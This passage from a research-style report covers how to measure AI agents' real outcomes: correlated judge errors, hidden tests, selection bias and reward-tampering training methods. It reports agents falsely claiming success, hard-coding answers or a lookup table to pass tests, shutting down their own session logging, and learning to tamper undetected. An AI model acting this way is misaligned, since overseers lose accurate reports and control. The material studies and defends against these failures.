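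Agreement above the rate for random choice is unsurprising, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who both got a question wrong would probably also agree more than a third of the time. Whatever the reason for the agreement, a judge that gives the same wrong answer will mark it correct. Kim and colleagues showed this by using the most accurate model from each company as a judge and counting other models as right when they matched its answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were wrong.

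Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a more refined measure of similarity called CAPA. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, and CAPA corrects for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the chance that the two models pick the same option, if each picks according to the probabilities it gives the options. The term c_exp is the same chance for two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.8, with four options per question. Then c_exp is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 0.653. If the models agree with probability 0.75, κ is 0.28. A κ of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models would.

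Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. Models more similar to a judge tended to score higher, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since more accurate models tend to be more similar to a capable judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

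In a further comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues doubt that this is because good models get only the hardest questions wrong, an explanation that would fit Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They also stress that their results about judges are correlations. To show that similarity causes the higher scores, someone would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

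### Results from newer models

Most work from 2026 also finds that separately built models tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. The paper proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to err together, which requires already knowing their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

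*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that two models from different developers were more alike in which claims they got wrong than two from the same developer. It uses error consistency, which resembles CAPA but is based only on whether each model is right or wrong. A large Qwen model and a Gemma model scored 0.78, while two Qwen models of different sizes scored 0.52. These scores come from one run on one set of claims, so they don't establish that a smaller model from the same developer generally makes a better second checker. They do show that knowing who developed two models isn't a reliable way to predict whether they will make the same errors.

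In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The human figure comes from separate research, which may have used more or less predictable questions, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

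The main evidence that separately built checkers make different errors comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), in which three leading models checked agents' work against lists of criteria. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks, and some models were too strict while others were too lenient. This is encouraging, but the overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models erred. If overlap means the errors two models share divided by all the errors either makes, independent checkers with a 10% error rate would overlap by 5%, and those with a 30% error rate by 18%. An overlap of 16% could therefore mean clear correlation or none. Still, models may well differ more when judging long transcripts against many criteria than when answering multiple-choice questions, because there are more ways to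 go wrong.

### Judges and their own answers

A model that judges its own work is an extreme case of shared error. If it had a fact wrong when it wrote the answer, it will probably have the same fact wrong when it marks the answer, so the error can pass even without favouritism. Researchers call a judge's tendency to rate its own output more highly than it deserves "self-preference". It is hard to tell whether a high rating is undeserved, because some models' answers really are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that simple comparisons can mix bias with quality.

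*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank each judge gives its own medical answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), however, self-preference disappeared under blind judging. Ten models judged sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so the material carried no trace of anyone's writing style. When selections were labeled, judges raised scores for those marked as their own and lowered them for those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them. Judges may respond to familiar wording in ordinary text, which would remain after names are removed. That would explain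 the results of both studies, but the tasks were so different that it remains a guess.

Evidence is mixed on whether judge models favour their own model family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, found positive bias scores in nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points relative to other judges, while a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) corrected for human scores of the same answers and found no family effect distinguishable from chance.

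Most of these measures compare one judge with other judges, so they can't detect a bias that all the judges share, such as giving higher scores to answers with a confident tone. A team that finds no self-preference in its judge has ruled out one bias, but not the larger problem of errors that all judges share.

### What different kinds of diversity buy

The evidence so far suggests that choosing judges from different developers does little to reduce shared errors. The effect of different training data is harder to isolate, because Kim, Goel and their colleagues compared finished models that differ in many ways at once. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off in software, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Two judges tuned on the same labelled tickets could also become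 less diverse, because tuning would remove the errors those tickets expose and leave both judges with the errors they don't. Using separate tickets for each judge is an easy precaution, similar to Knight and Leveson's use of separate acceptance tests for each program version.

A different design does not guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared tendencies from training, an over-literal reading of the criteria, or disagreement among the human raters could explain this. Rater disagreement complicates every study of this kind, because when the reference label is wrong, the study counts two correct checkers as making the same error.

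What should help most is making different cases hard for each checker. If checkers A and B come from different methods, each with its own difficulty function, the Eckhardt and Lee formula becomes

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed that deliberately different development decisions make different behaviour likely. Littlewood found in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that forced diversity could in theory do better than independence if the cases that were hard for A were easy for B.

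Giving a second checker different evidence is the most direct way to change which cases are hard for it. Suppose that a fifth of the support desk's unsolved tickets end with the customer saying thank you. A transcript judge misses 90% of those and 5% of the others, or 22% overall. Adding a second, equally accurate transcript judge, whose misses are independent of the first's on any given ticket, still leaves 16.4% of unsolved tickets undetected. Suppose the second checker is instead a telephone call, which misses 30% of unsolved tickets because customers don't pick up, regardless of what is in the transcript. The share of unsolved tickets that both checkers miss then falls to 0.22 × 0.30 = 6.6%, even though the call is less accurate than the second judge.

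The calculation assumes that thanking the agent and ignoring the telephone are unrelated, but they may be related. Customers who have given up may neither open a second ticket nor answer a call, so the 14-day search and the telephone survey could miss the same people. The company can check this if it knows that some tickets are unsolved, for instance from technicians' visits. With 200 such tickets, two checkers that each miss 10% would both miss about 2 tickets if they were independent and about 11 if ρ were 0.5, a difference that a support desk can detect. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems where lives depend on failure rates near one in a billion.

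## Choosing an outcome to measure and cases to measure it on

A second checker adds most when it uses different evidence from the first, so anyone setting up an outcome measurement has to choose what evidence it will use. They also have to choose the cases, because even an accurate measurement gives a misleading average if they apply it only to cases that were likely to go well.

The support desk has five main options:

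| What the measurement reads | Cost | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | Almost none | None | Whatever the agent got wrong or left out |
| The transcript, through a judge | One model call per ticket | Seconds | Events outside the transcript, and evidence the judge overlooks |
| Results on hidden tests | Expert time to write them, little to run them | Minutes | Requirements that no test covers |
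| Records in outside systems | Work to connect and maintain | Seconds to weeks | Effects that no system records |
| Findings of a later human audit | Staff time for every case | Days to weeks | Cases outside the sample, and facts the auditor doesn't look up |

The agent's own report is the weakest of these. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then used the tool records to see which files each agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent read even one line of it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final reply or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents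 that opened every file.

A separate judge can recognise failures that an agent reported as successes, using evidence the agent already had. In *RUIBench* (2026), two agents that operate robots claimed completion in 82.1% and 70.9% of the episodes they failed. A separate judge saw only the final camera frames, which the agents had also received, and recognised 70.2% of one agent's false claims and 80.9% of the other's.

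### The signup-page experiment

In July 2026, two independent researchers compared an agent's report, a judge's assessment and an outside record on the same task. They got the idea from a live web service whose agent judged its own work. Over about six weeks, the agent approved all 57 of its evaluated work cycles, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website's signup pages to attract more signups. A simulator calculated the number of signups from four features of the pages: whether they had a clear signup button, their size, the number of steps in the process and the length of the text. After each change, an evaluator either accepted the new version or restored the last accepted one.

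The first evaluator relied on the agent's report. The second, a judge model stronger than the agent, read the agent's summary, the complete files, the differences from the live version and its own earlier verdicts. It had instructions to demand evidence, reject by default and remember that decorative additions can reduce signups. The third evaluator read the simulated signup count, which the researchers kept on a network the agent could not reach, and accepted a change only if the count rose. Each evaluator oversaw three runs of six changes, making 54 changes across all three evaluators.

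The site began with an average of 33.3 signups. The agent claimed that all 54 changes were improvements, but 56% of them brought either no gain or a loss.

| Evaluator | Share of accepted changes with no gain or a loss | Share of real improvements accepted | Signups at the best point | Signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 56% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 44% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
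| Signup count | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

One run under the first evaluator shows how the losses happened. The agent's first three changes removed needless steps and added a clear button, and signups rose from 33 to 104. Its next three changes added praise from users, an email box and a named testimonial, all commonly recommended for such pages, but signups fell to 91. The evaluator accepted all six changes.

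The zero in the last row is true by definition, since the third evaluator accepted only changes that raised the count. The main finding is the judge's percentages, which correspond to only 18 changes. The judge accepted 5 of the 8 improvements and 4 of the 10 other changes. A judge that accepted nine changes at random would do at least this well about 32% of the time. The strong judge in this experiment therefore made serious errors in both directions, but the sample is too small to give more than a rough idea of how often such a judge would make them.

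The judge's explanations suggest why it failed. It accepted a new banner and a list of benefits because they seemed to make signing up easier, but signups fell by 23. The judge could detect that the page had grown, but the files had no information about how much large pages deterred the simulated visitors.

Park and Choi tested this explanation with a control task in which the files showed whether the agent had succeeded. The pages needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge now made no errors. The agent's report was still useless, and half of the changes accepted because of it achieved nothing.

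Park and Choi decided how the simulated visitors respond and withheld this from the judge, so a sceptic could say that they built the judge's failure into the main task. They reply that real websites behave in much the same way. By some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible have no effect or do harm when companies test them on randomly chosen visitors. This makes the direction of the result believable, but the size of the judge's error depends on the simulator's settings, as they acknowledge.

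They also call the study a pilot. It used one agent model and one open-ended task, and they had not finished the procedure for freezing their registered plan. That plan counted an accepted change as an error only if it had exactly zero effect. By that definition, no evaluator made any errors on the main task, because all the bad changes the evaluators accepted did harm. Counting harmful changes as errors is plainly sensible, but it departs from the registered plan.

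An outside record, such as the signup count, can also be a poor proxy. In one cycle, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. The count rose by 7, and the judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified signups. In the experiment, this rejection counts as one of the judge's errors, though many companies would also reject the change. Someone has to ask what would raise an outside record without helping anyone.

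### When a transcript is enough

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) seems at first to contradict the signup-page result. The researchers gave coding agents 154 programming-contest problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the test files. A judge then read each problem and the submitted program. Among 308 submissions from two of the agents, human reviewers confirmed 12 cases of reward hacking, such as programs with the expected answers written into them. GPT-5, acting as the judge, found 10 of the 12 and raised three false alarms. The two cases it missed were both on a problem with an incorrect test.

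But this judge had an easier task than predicting how visitors will respond to a web page, because anyone who reads a program can see an answer copied into it. The sample is also very small, and only about a third of the 12 cases came from problems with sound tests. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger programs with less clear goals.

Even when the transcript contains the evidence, a judge may not use it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program had compared the final database with the state the task required. Agents failed 1,730 tasks, and in 616 of those failures (36% of failures and 6% of all conversations) they told the customer the job was done.

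Advani then asked five judge models to tell these false successes from real ones, using five prompts. He scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. A judge that also received the full task specification did no better. The transcripts included the agents' tool calls, so the judges had much of the evidence they needed, but they relied too heavily on confident closing messages.

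These judges are older models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may read tool calls more carefully. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its judge could generally detect from the tool calls when an agent had claimed success without finishing the task. Before relying on a judge, a team should test it on cases with known outcomes, including some in which the agent sounds confident and is wrong.

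A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better than Advani's judges, with an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged a tenth of the conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell below 0.70 when it was moved between airline and retail conversations. It also could not replace the database, because some of its training labels came from there. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) also show in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that many failure detectors get much of their accuracy from superficial patterns, such as failed runs being longer. A classifier like Advani's can help a company decide which tickets to investigate, but it is a poor measure of how many problems the agent solved.

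### What hidden tests add

Hidden tests did little to help detect reward hacking in EvilGenie, probably because they closely resembled the visible ones. For each problem, Gabor and colleagues hid a random 30% of the existing tests, up to ten. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacks, three used partial shortcuts, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other programs with shortcuts passed all the visible and hidden tests.

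Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, wrote hidden tests that differed in kind from the visible ones. Their 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Each visible test checks one feature, and most hidden tests need several features to work together. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether a program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test asks for all three in one query. The measure of interest is the gap

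Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

where each s is the share of tests the program passes. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the visible results hardly distinguished good programs from bad ones. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping could not find columns that came from a join.

In the most extreme case, the agent had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the lookup table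 scored higher on the visible tests.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues call this a reward hacking gap, but deliberate exploits were rare. Some of the gap must reflect difficulty, since combining three features is harder than implementing each alone. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, while the gap on the C compiler grew by 25. Someone choosing an outcome measure doesn't need to settle the cause, because the program fails its user whether the gap comes from exploits or from difficulty.

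Hidden tests also catch only the kinds of failure their author thought to test for. Zhao and colleagues tested another C compiler, which Claude had written under human supervision against an established suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid C programs that it accepted when it should have rejected them. The established suite checked only whether valid programs ran correctly, so it could not have revealed this fault.

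### Finding where the answer is stored

The findings conflict less once we ask where the evidence of success is. If the company wants to know whether the agent promised a refund it was not allowed to give, the evidence is in the transcript, and a judge that has done well on known cases will probably be enough, as in EvilGenie. If the agent writes scripts that repair router settings, hidden tests are a good choice, provided they combine faults in ways that the visible tests do not. The payment system's records are the place to check whether a refund went through, since Advani's results show how often an agent can claim to have done something when the records show otherwise. If success depends on how people or equipment behave afterwards, as in the signup-page experiment, the company has to observe what they do.

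Records are better when they describe the outcome directly. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), for example, tests a software upgrade by starting the application and checking which version is running, instead of reading the version from a configuration file. The support desk could also read the router's connection log, which would show the evening dropouts whether or not the customer wrote again. The log would not show that she had switched to using her phone.

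Outside records also miss damage that nobody thought to check for. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes an agent that shut down the process recording its own session, yet the task still counted as solved. The paper found that agents faked results most often in open-ended scientific tasks, where no automatic check could detect the faking. For such tasks, a company may have to pay for human audits.

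Human auditors also need evidence from outside the conversation. In an example from *GAUGE* (2026), a simulated customer asks an agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple. The agent reports that the changes went through, but one order never changed. The conversation still gets 7 out of 7 from an automatic satisfaction scorer and 5.5 from a panel of people. An auditor checking a support desk's router repairs should therefore test the router or visit the customer.

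### Outcomes that appear only where the agent acts

The company also has to choose which tickets to count. Suppose 100 tickets arrive, 70 easy and 30 hard. The agent handles all the easy ones and solves 90% of them. It handles each hard one with probability 0.1, passing the rest to human staff, and solves 30% of the hard ones it handles. On average it handles 73 tickets and solves 63 + 0.9 = 63.9 of them, so the observed success rate is 63.9/73, or 87.5%. If it had handled all 100 tickets, it would have solved 63 + 9 = 72 on average.

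The agent solves 87.5% of the tickets it takes on, but that is the wrong figure for a manager considering letting it handle every ticket. It is also a poor guide to whether training is working. If an update taught the agent to decline every hard ticket, the observed success rate would rise to 90%, even though the agent would solve slightly fewer tickets.

The company can correct the figure by giving more weight to the kinds of ticket the agent rarely handles. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, estimates the success rate over all N tickets as

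(1/N) Σ AᵢYᵢ / pᵢ

Here Aᵢ is 1 if the agent handled ticket i and 0 if it didn't, Yᵢ is 1 if the agent solved it, and pᵢ is the probability that the agent would handle it. An easy ticket has a weight of 1/1 = 1 and a hard one 1/0.1 = 10, because each hard ticket the agent handled stands for ten that arrived. The estimate is then (63 × 1 + 0.9 × 10)/100 = 72%, the true rate. The method works because Aᵢ is 1 with probability pᵢ, so Aᵢ/pᵢ averages 1 for every kind of ticket.

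The weighted estimate is noisier than it would be if the agent handled every ticket, because about three hard tickets have to represent thirty. With 100 tickets, the standard error is 9.7 percentage points instead of 3.5. In about 4% of such batches, the agent would handle no hard tickets, so the data would contain nothing about them. If the agent never handles some kind of ticket, pᵢ is 0 for those tickets and weighting can't correct for their absence.

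Weighting also relies on the hard tickets the agent handled being like the ones it declined. Suppose instead that the agent recognises three of the thirty faults and takes only those. It solves 80% of them, but would solve only 10% of the other 27. The true success rate over all tickets is (63 + 2.4 + 2.7)/100 = 68.1%. A company that knew only that the agent handles a tenth of hard tickets would still use a weight of 10 and estimate (63 + 24)/100 = 87%.

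Published evaluations also select cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that Smyth and colleagues tested, refused three of the five review tasks, so its results describe only the other two. In a second dataset, Advani found false claims of success in 75.8% of failures, but he counted only failures in which the agent had declared a result, which excluded 3,120 runs that stopped partway. Gabor and colleagues' reviewers mainly read submissions that at least one automatic method had flagged, so their count could leave out reward hacks that no method flagged. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges each matched human labels in 19 of 25 cases, but the paper treats this comparison as an audit aimed at disagreements, not as an estimate of the judges' accuracy. These choices are reasonable, but the resulting percentages do not describe all cases.

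### Letting chance choose some of the cases

The surest way to learn about tickets the agent declines is to give it some anyway. The company might pick a random fifth of the declined tickets and assign them to the agent, with a person ready to step in. The company then weights each ticket the agent chose by 1 and each randomly assigned ticket by 5. It no longer has to estimate how the agent chooses, because it set the one-fifth probability itself.

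In the example with the three recognised faults, the agent would on average receive about 5.4 of the 27 declined tickets and solve 0.54. The estimate becomes (63 + 2.4 + 0.54 × 5)/100 = 68.1%, which is correct. In the original example, the same procedure has a standard error of 6.7 points, against 9.7 for weighting alone. However, the agent also fails on about four more hard tickets in every hundred that arrive. That may be acceptable when the problem is a slow router. If some customers use the line for medical alarms, the company should exclude their tickets from the random assignment and accept having no estimate for them.

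Random assignment can also show whether the agent caused an improvement. Suppose recurrence falls from 10% to 8% after an update. The router's manufacturer may have fixed a fault in the same month, and recurrence would then have fallen anyway. To find out, the company needs a random holdout group of customers who are served by human staff or the old version of the agent. If recurrence in that group also falls to 8%, the update probably did little.

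The new agent serves the customers in the checking share but not those in the holdout group, so only the holdout group shows what would have happened without the agent. If the old service was worse, the customers in the holdout group are worse off for the sake of this comparison.

### Waiting for the outcome

The 14-day search can give a falsely low figure if the company runs it too soon. Suppose the true recurrence rate is 10% and returning problems come back at an even pace over the 14 days. Tickets closed during the last 14 days have had, on average, only seven days for the problem to return. Their measured recurrence rate will be about 5%, and the newest version of the agent will seem to have halved the rate. The company should count only tickets that closed at least 14 days ago and record which version handled each one.

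A three-day search would give faster answers, but it could reward the agent for recommending restarts that keep a router working for only a week. Those restarts would lower three-day recurrence and leave 14-day recurrence unchanged. The three-day figure is useful as long as the company keeps collecting the 14-day figure and checks that the two still rise and fall together.

Noise makes the delay a bigger problem. The simulator in the signup-page experiment responded at once and without random variation, so its third evaluator could safely accept any change that raised the count. Park and Choi point out that with real, noisy data the same rule can reject improvements. Suppose the desk compares 1,000 tickets before an update with 1,000 after it, and accepts the update if recurrence is lower. An update that truly reduces recurrence from 10% to 9% would fail this test about 22% of the time, and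 a useless update would pass it about half the time.

The company could require stronger evidence, such as a fall of at least two standard errors. Useless updates would then pass only about 2% of the time, but the real improvement would pass only 11%. To accept the real improvement 80% of the time, the desk would need about 14,000 tickets on each side of the comparison. At 1,000 tickets a fortnight, that is about half a year before the update and another half-year after it. For small improvements, the company would do better to test several updates together, or to accept that it can detect only large effects.

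## Keeping the actor from altering the measurement

Once a company has chosen an outcome to measure, it must ensure that the agent can change the reading only by changing the outcome. A support desk agent that can merge tickets can lower measured recurrence without fixing any routers. Developers can arrange the training so that the agent gains nothing by tampering, and engineers can put the measurement out of its reach. The company needs protection like this because no learning method can reliably recover the true outcome from tampered readings.

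### What an agent cannot learn from corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each state s a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The corruption function C_s can turn any true reward into any observed one, and it can differ between states. It covers faulty sensors, badly written rewards and tampering. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, C_s turns every true reward into 1, the highest possible reading.

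They judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects over t steps than the best policy would if it knew the true rewards. Their no-free-lunch theorem covers the case where any true reward and any corruption are possible. For every policy π,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

The proof pairs every possible world with one where each true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) instead of Ṙ(s). The second world's corruption function undoes this change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. It therefore cannot tell them apart and behaves the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so the agent can do better in one only by doing worse in the other.

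Suppose the support desk agent can either repair a router or merge tickets, and observes a reward of 0 for repairing and 1 for merging. In one world these rewards are correct, perhaps because the tickets really are duplicates. In a second world the true rewards are reversed. After t steps, an agent that always merges has no regret in the first world and a regret of t in the second. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has an average regret of t/2 in both, and no strategy can guarantee less.

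Everitt and colleagues say this result is unsurprising, because the theorem allows every conceivable corruption. They therefore tried an easier problem, with plenty of good states, free movement between states and at most two corrupt states. If any of n states could be corrupt, the agent's average loss per step could still approach 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten states. This held even for an agent that treated observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones, because it had no way to know which states were corrupt.

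Information about a state's reward from outside that state helps the agent detect corruption. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check that reading against. Suppose two states each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt. If the agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). If the agent can instead observe both rewards from each state and sees (0, 1) both times, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

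More generally, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from at least one state known to be uncorrupted. It can also learn it from more than 2q states if at most q of them are corrupt, because most of the readings are then correct. For a company, the first condition means having one measurement that the agent certainly cannot alter, and the second means limiting how many measurements the agent can corrupt at once. An agent with administrator rights could alter every record in the ticket system, so ten reports from it would count as one source.

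### When training gives an agent a reason to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has an incentive to tamper. In these diagrams, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it maximises and circles are everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X can affect Y, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks information available when the agent makes it. The agent has an incentive to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise its observed reward. Both conditions can hold only if the event lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward.

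If the company trained its agent on recurrence, the diagram would contain at least two such paths:

reply → router works → customer's next message → recurrence reading → reward

merge → ticket records → recurrence reading → reward

The company wants the agent to use the first path, not the second. Keeping recurrence out of the reward removes the last arrow from both paths. Training then doesn't directly reward merging, although merging could still become more common if it raises the judge's scores.

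A missing path rules out an incentive, but an existing path shows only that one is possible, because the effect along it may be zero. The diagram can also be wrong if its author's knowledge is incomplete. Someone who didn't know that the agent could merge tickets would leave out the second path and wrongly conclude that the recurrence reading was safe.

A small grid game shows how removing one incentive can create another. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. A user corrects the function if the agent walks past. The agent can step on tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary agent that acts optimally uses the tiles to make both rewards positive, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

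One remedy is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing directly by changing the function later. But an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later actions has a reason to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. The agent loses that reason if it plans as if all its later actions would serve its current function. It then collects diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the tiles. A company should therefore check that a design that prevents tampering still lets people correct the reward.

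In another version of the game, the agent can falsify the reward function's input instead of changing the function itself, much as if it had taped pictures of diamonds to its camera. Merging tickets is this kind of tampering, because the search program runs correctly but on altered records. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's own internal estimate of the world, which the agent needs for planning. This works only if the reward function can interpret that estimate correctly. Their guarantees also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. None of the designs corrects a reward that was wrong to begin with.

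### Separating the action from the question

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned the idea of getting information from elsewhere into a training method. A supervisor scores actions by how good they are overall, including their later consequences, and this score is called approval. If the agent receives approval for the action it has just taken, and that action corrupted the score, training reinforces the tampering. Decoupled approval breaks this link:

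1. In state s, the policy draws an action a and, independently, a query k from the same probabilities.
2. The agent carries out a.
3. The supervisor scores k as a possible action in state s, which gives δ(s,k).
4. The score arrives as δ(s,k) + c, where c is any corruption that a has caused.
5. The update uses this score to make k more or less likely. It ignores a.

Suppose repairing deserves an approval of 1 and tampering 0, tampering adds 10 to the recorded score, and the policy picks each action half the time. If the agent is scored on the action it took, repairing scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so training favours tampering. With decoupling, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action is queried. Scores therefore average 1 + 5 = 6 for queries about repairing and 0 + 5 = 5 for queries about tampering, which preserves the true difference of 1 in favour of repairing.

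In symbols, the average update is

E[(δ(s,k) + c) ∇ log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s,k) ∇ log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k|s)]

The corruption separates into its own term because a and k are independent. The last factor in that term is zero, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and cannot all rise together. The corruption term is therefore zero on average, although a single update can still go in the wrong direction.

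This proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every query. If tampering instead added 10 only to queries about tampering, those queries would average 5 and queries about repairing would average 1, so training would favour tampering again. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. The supervisor must also accurately score actions the agent never took, which is harder than scoring actions with visible results.

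They also describe a variant in which the supervisor scores each proposed action before the agent carries it out. An action then cannot corrupt its own score, although an earlier action might already have corrupted the channel. They call this variant impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step, whereas decoupled approval lets the supervisor answer later.

In the experiments, an agent collected apples in simulated rooms. The simulator stored each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could move.

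| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The last row suggests that 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering, since the agent in that row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

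Penalizing an agent when a detector catches it tampering can teach it to evade the detector. In tests on a separate agent, the detector caught every episode with tampering, but the agent trained with the penalty tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These experiments were small and are now dated. The table averages two training runs for most methods, and the approval scores came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, which a real team would not have. The agents played games and needed about 100 million training steps, so the percentages don't show how often a language-model agent would tamper.

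### Training on forecasts instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied approval to language models. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary training credits an action with the rewards that follow it, through the γV(s′) term in the temporal-difference error. MONA removes that term, and each action earns only

r_MONA = r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that look useful to the overseer. It gains nothing from an action that makes a later reward easier to earn, unless the overseer approves of that action. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

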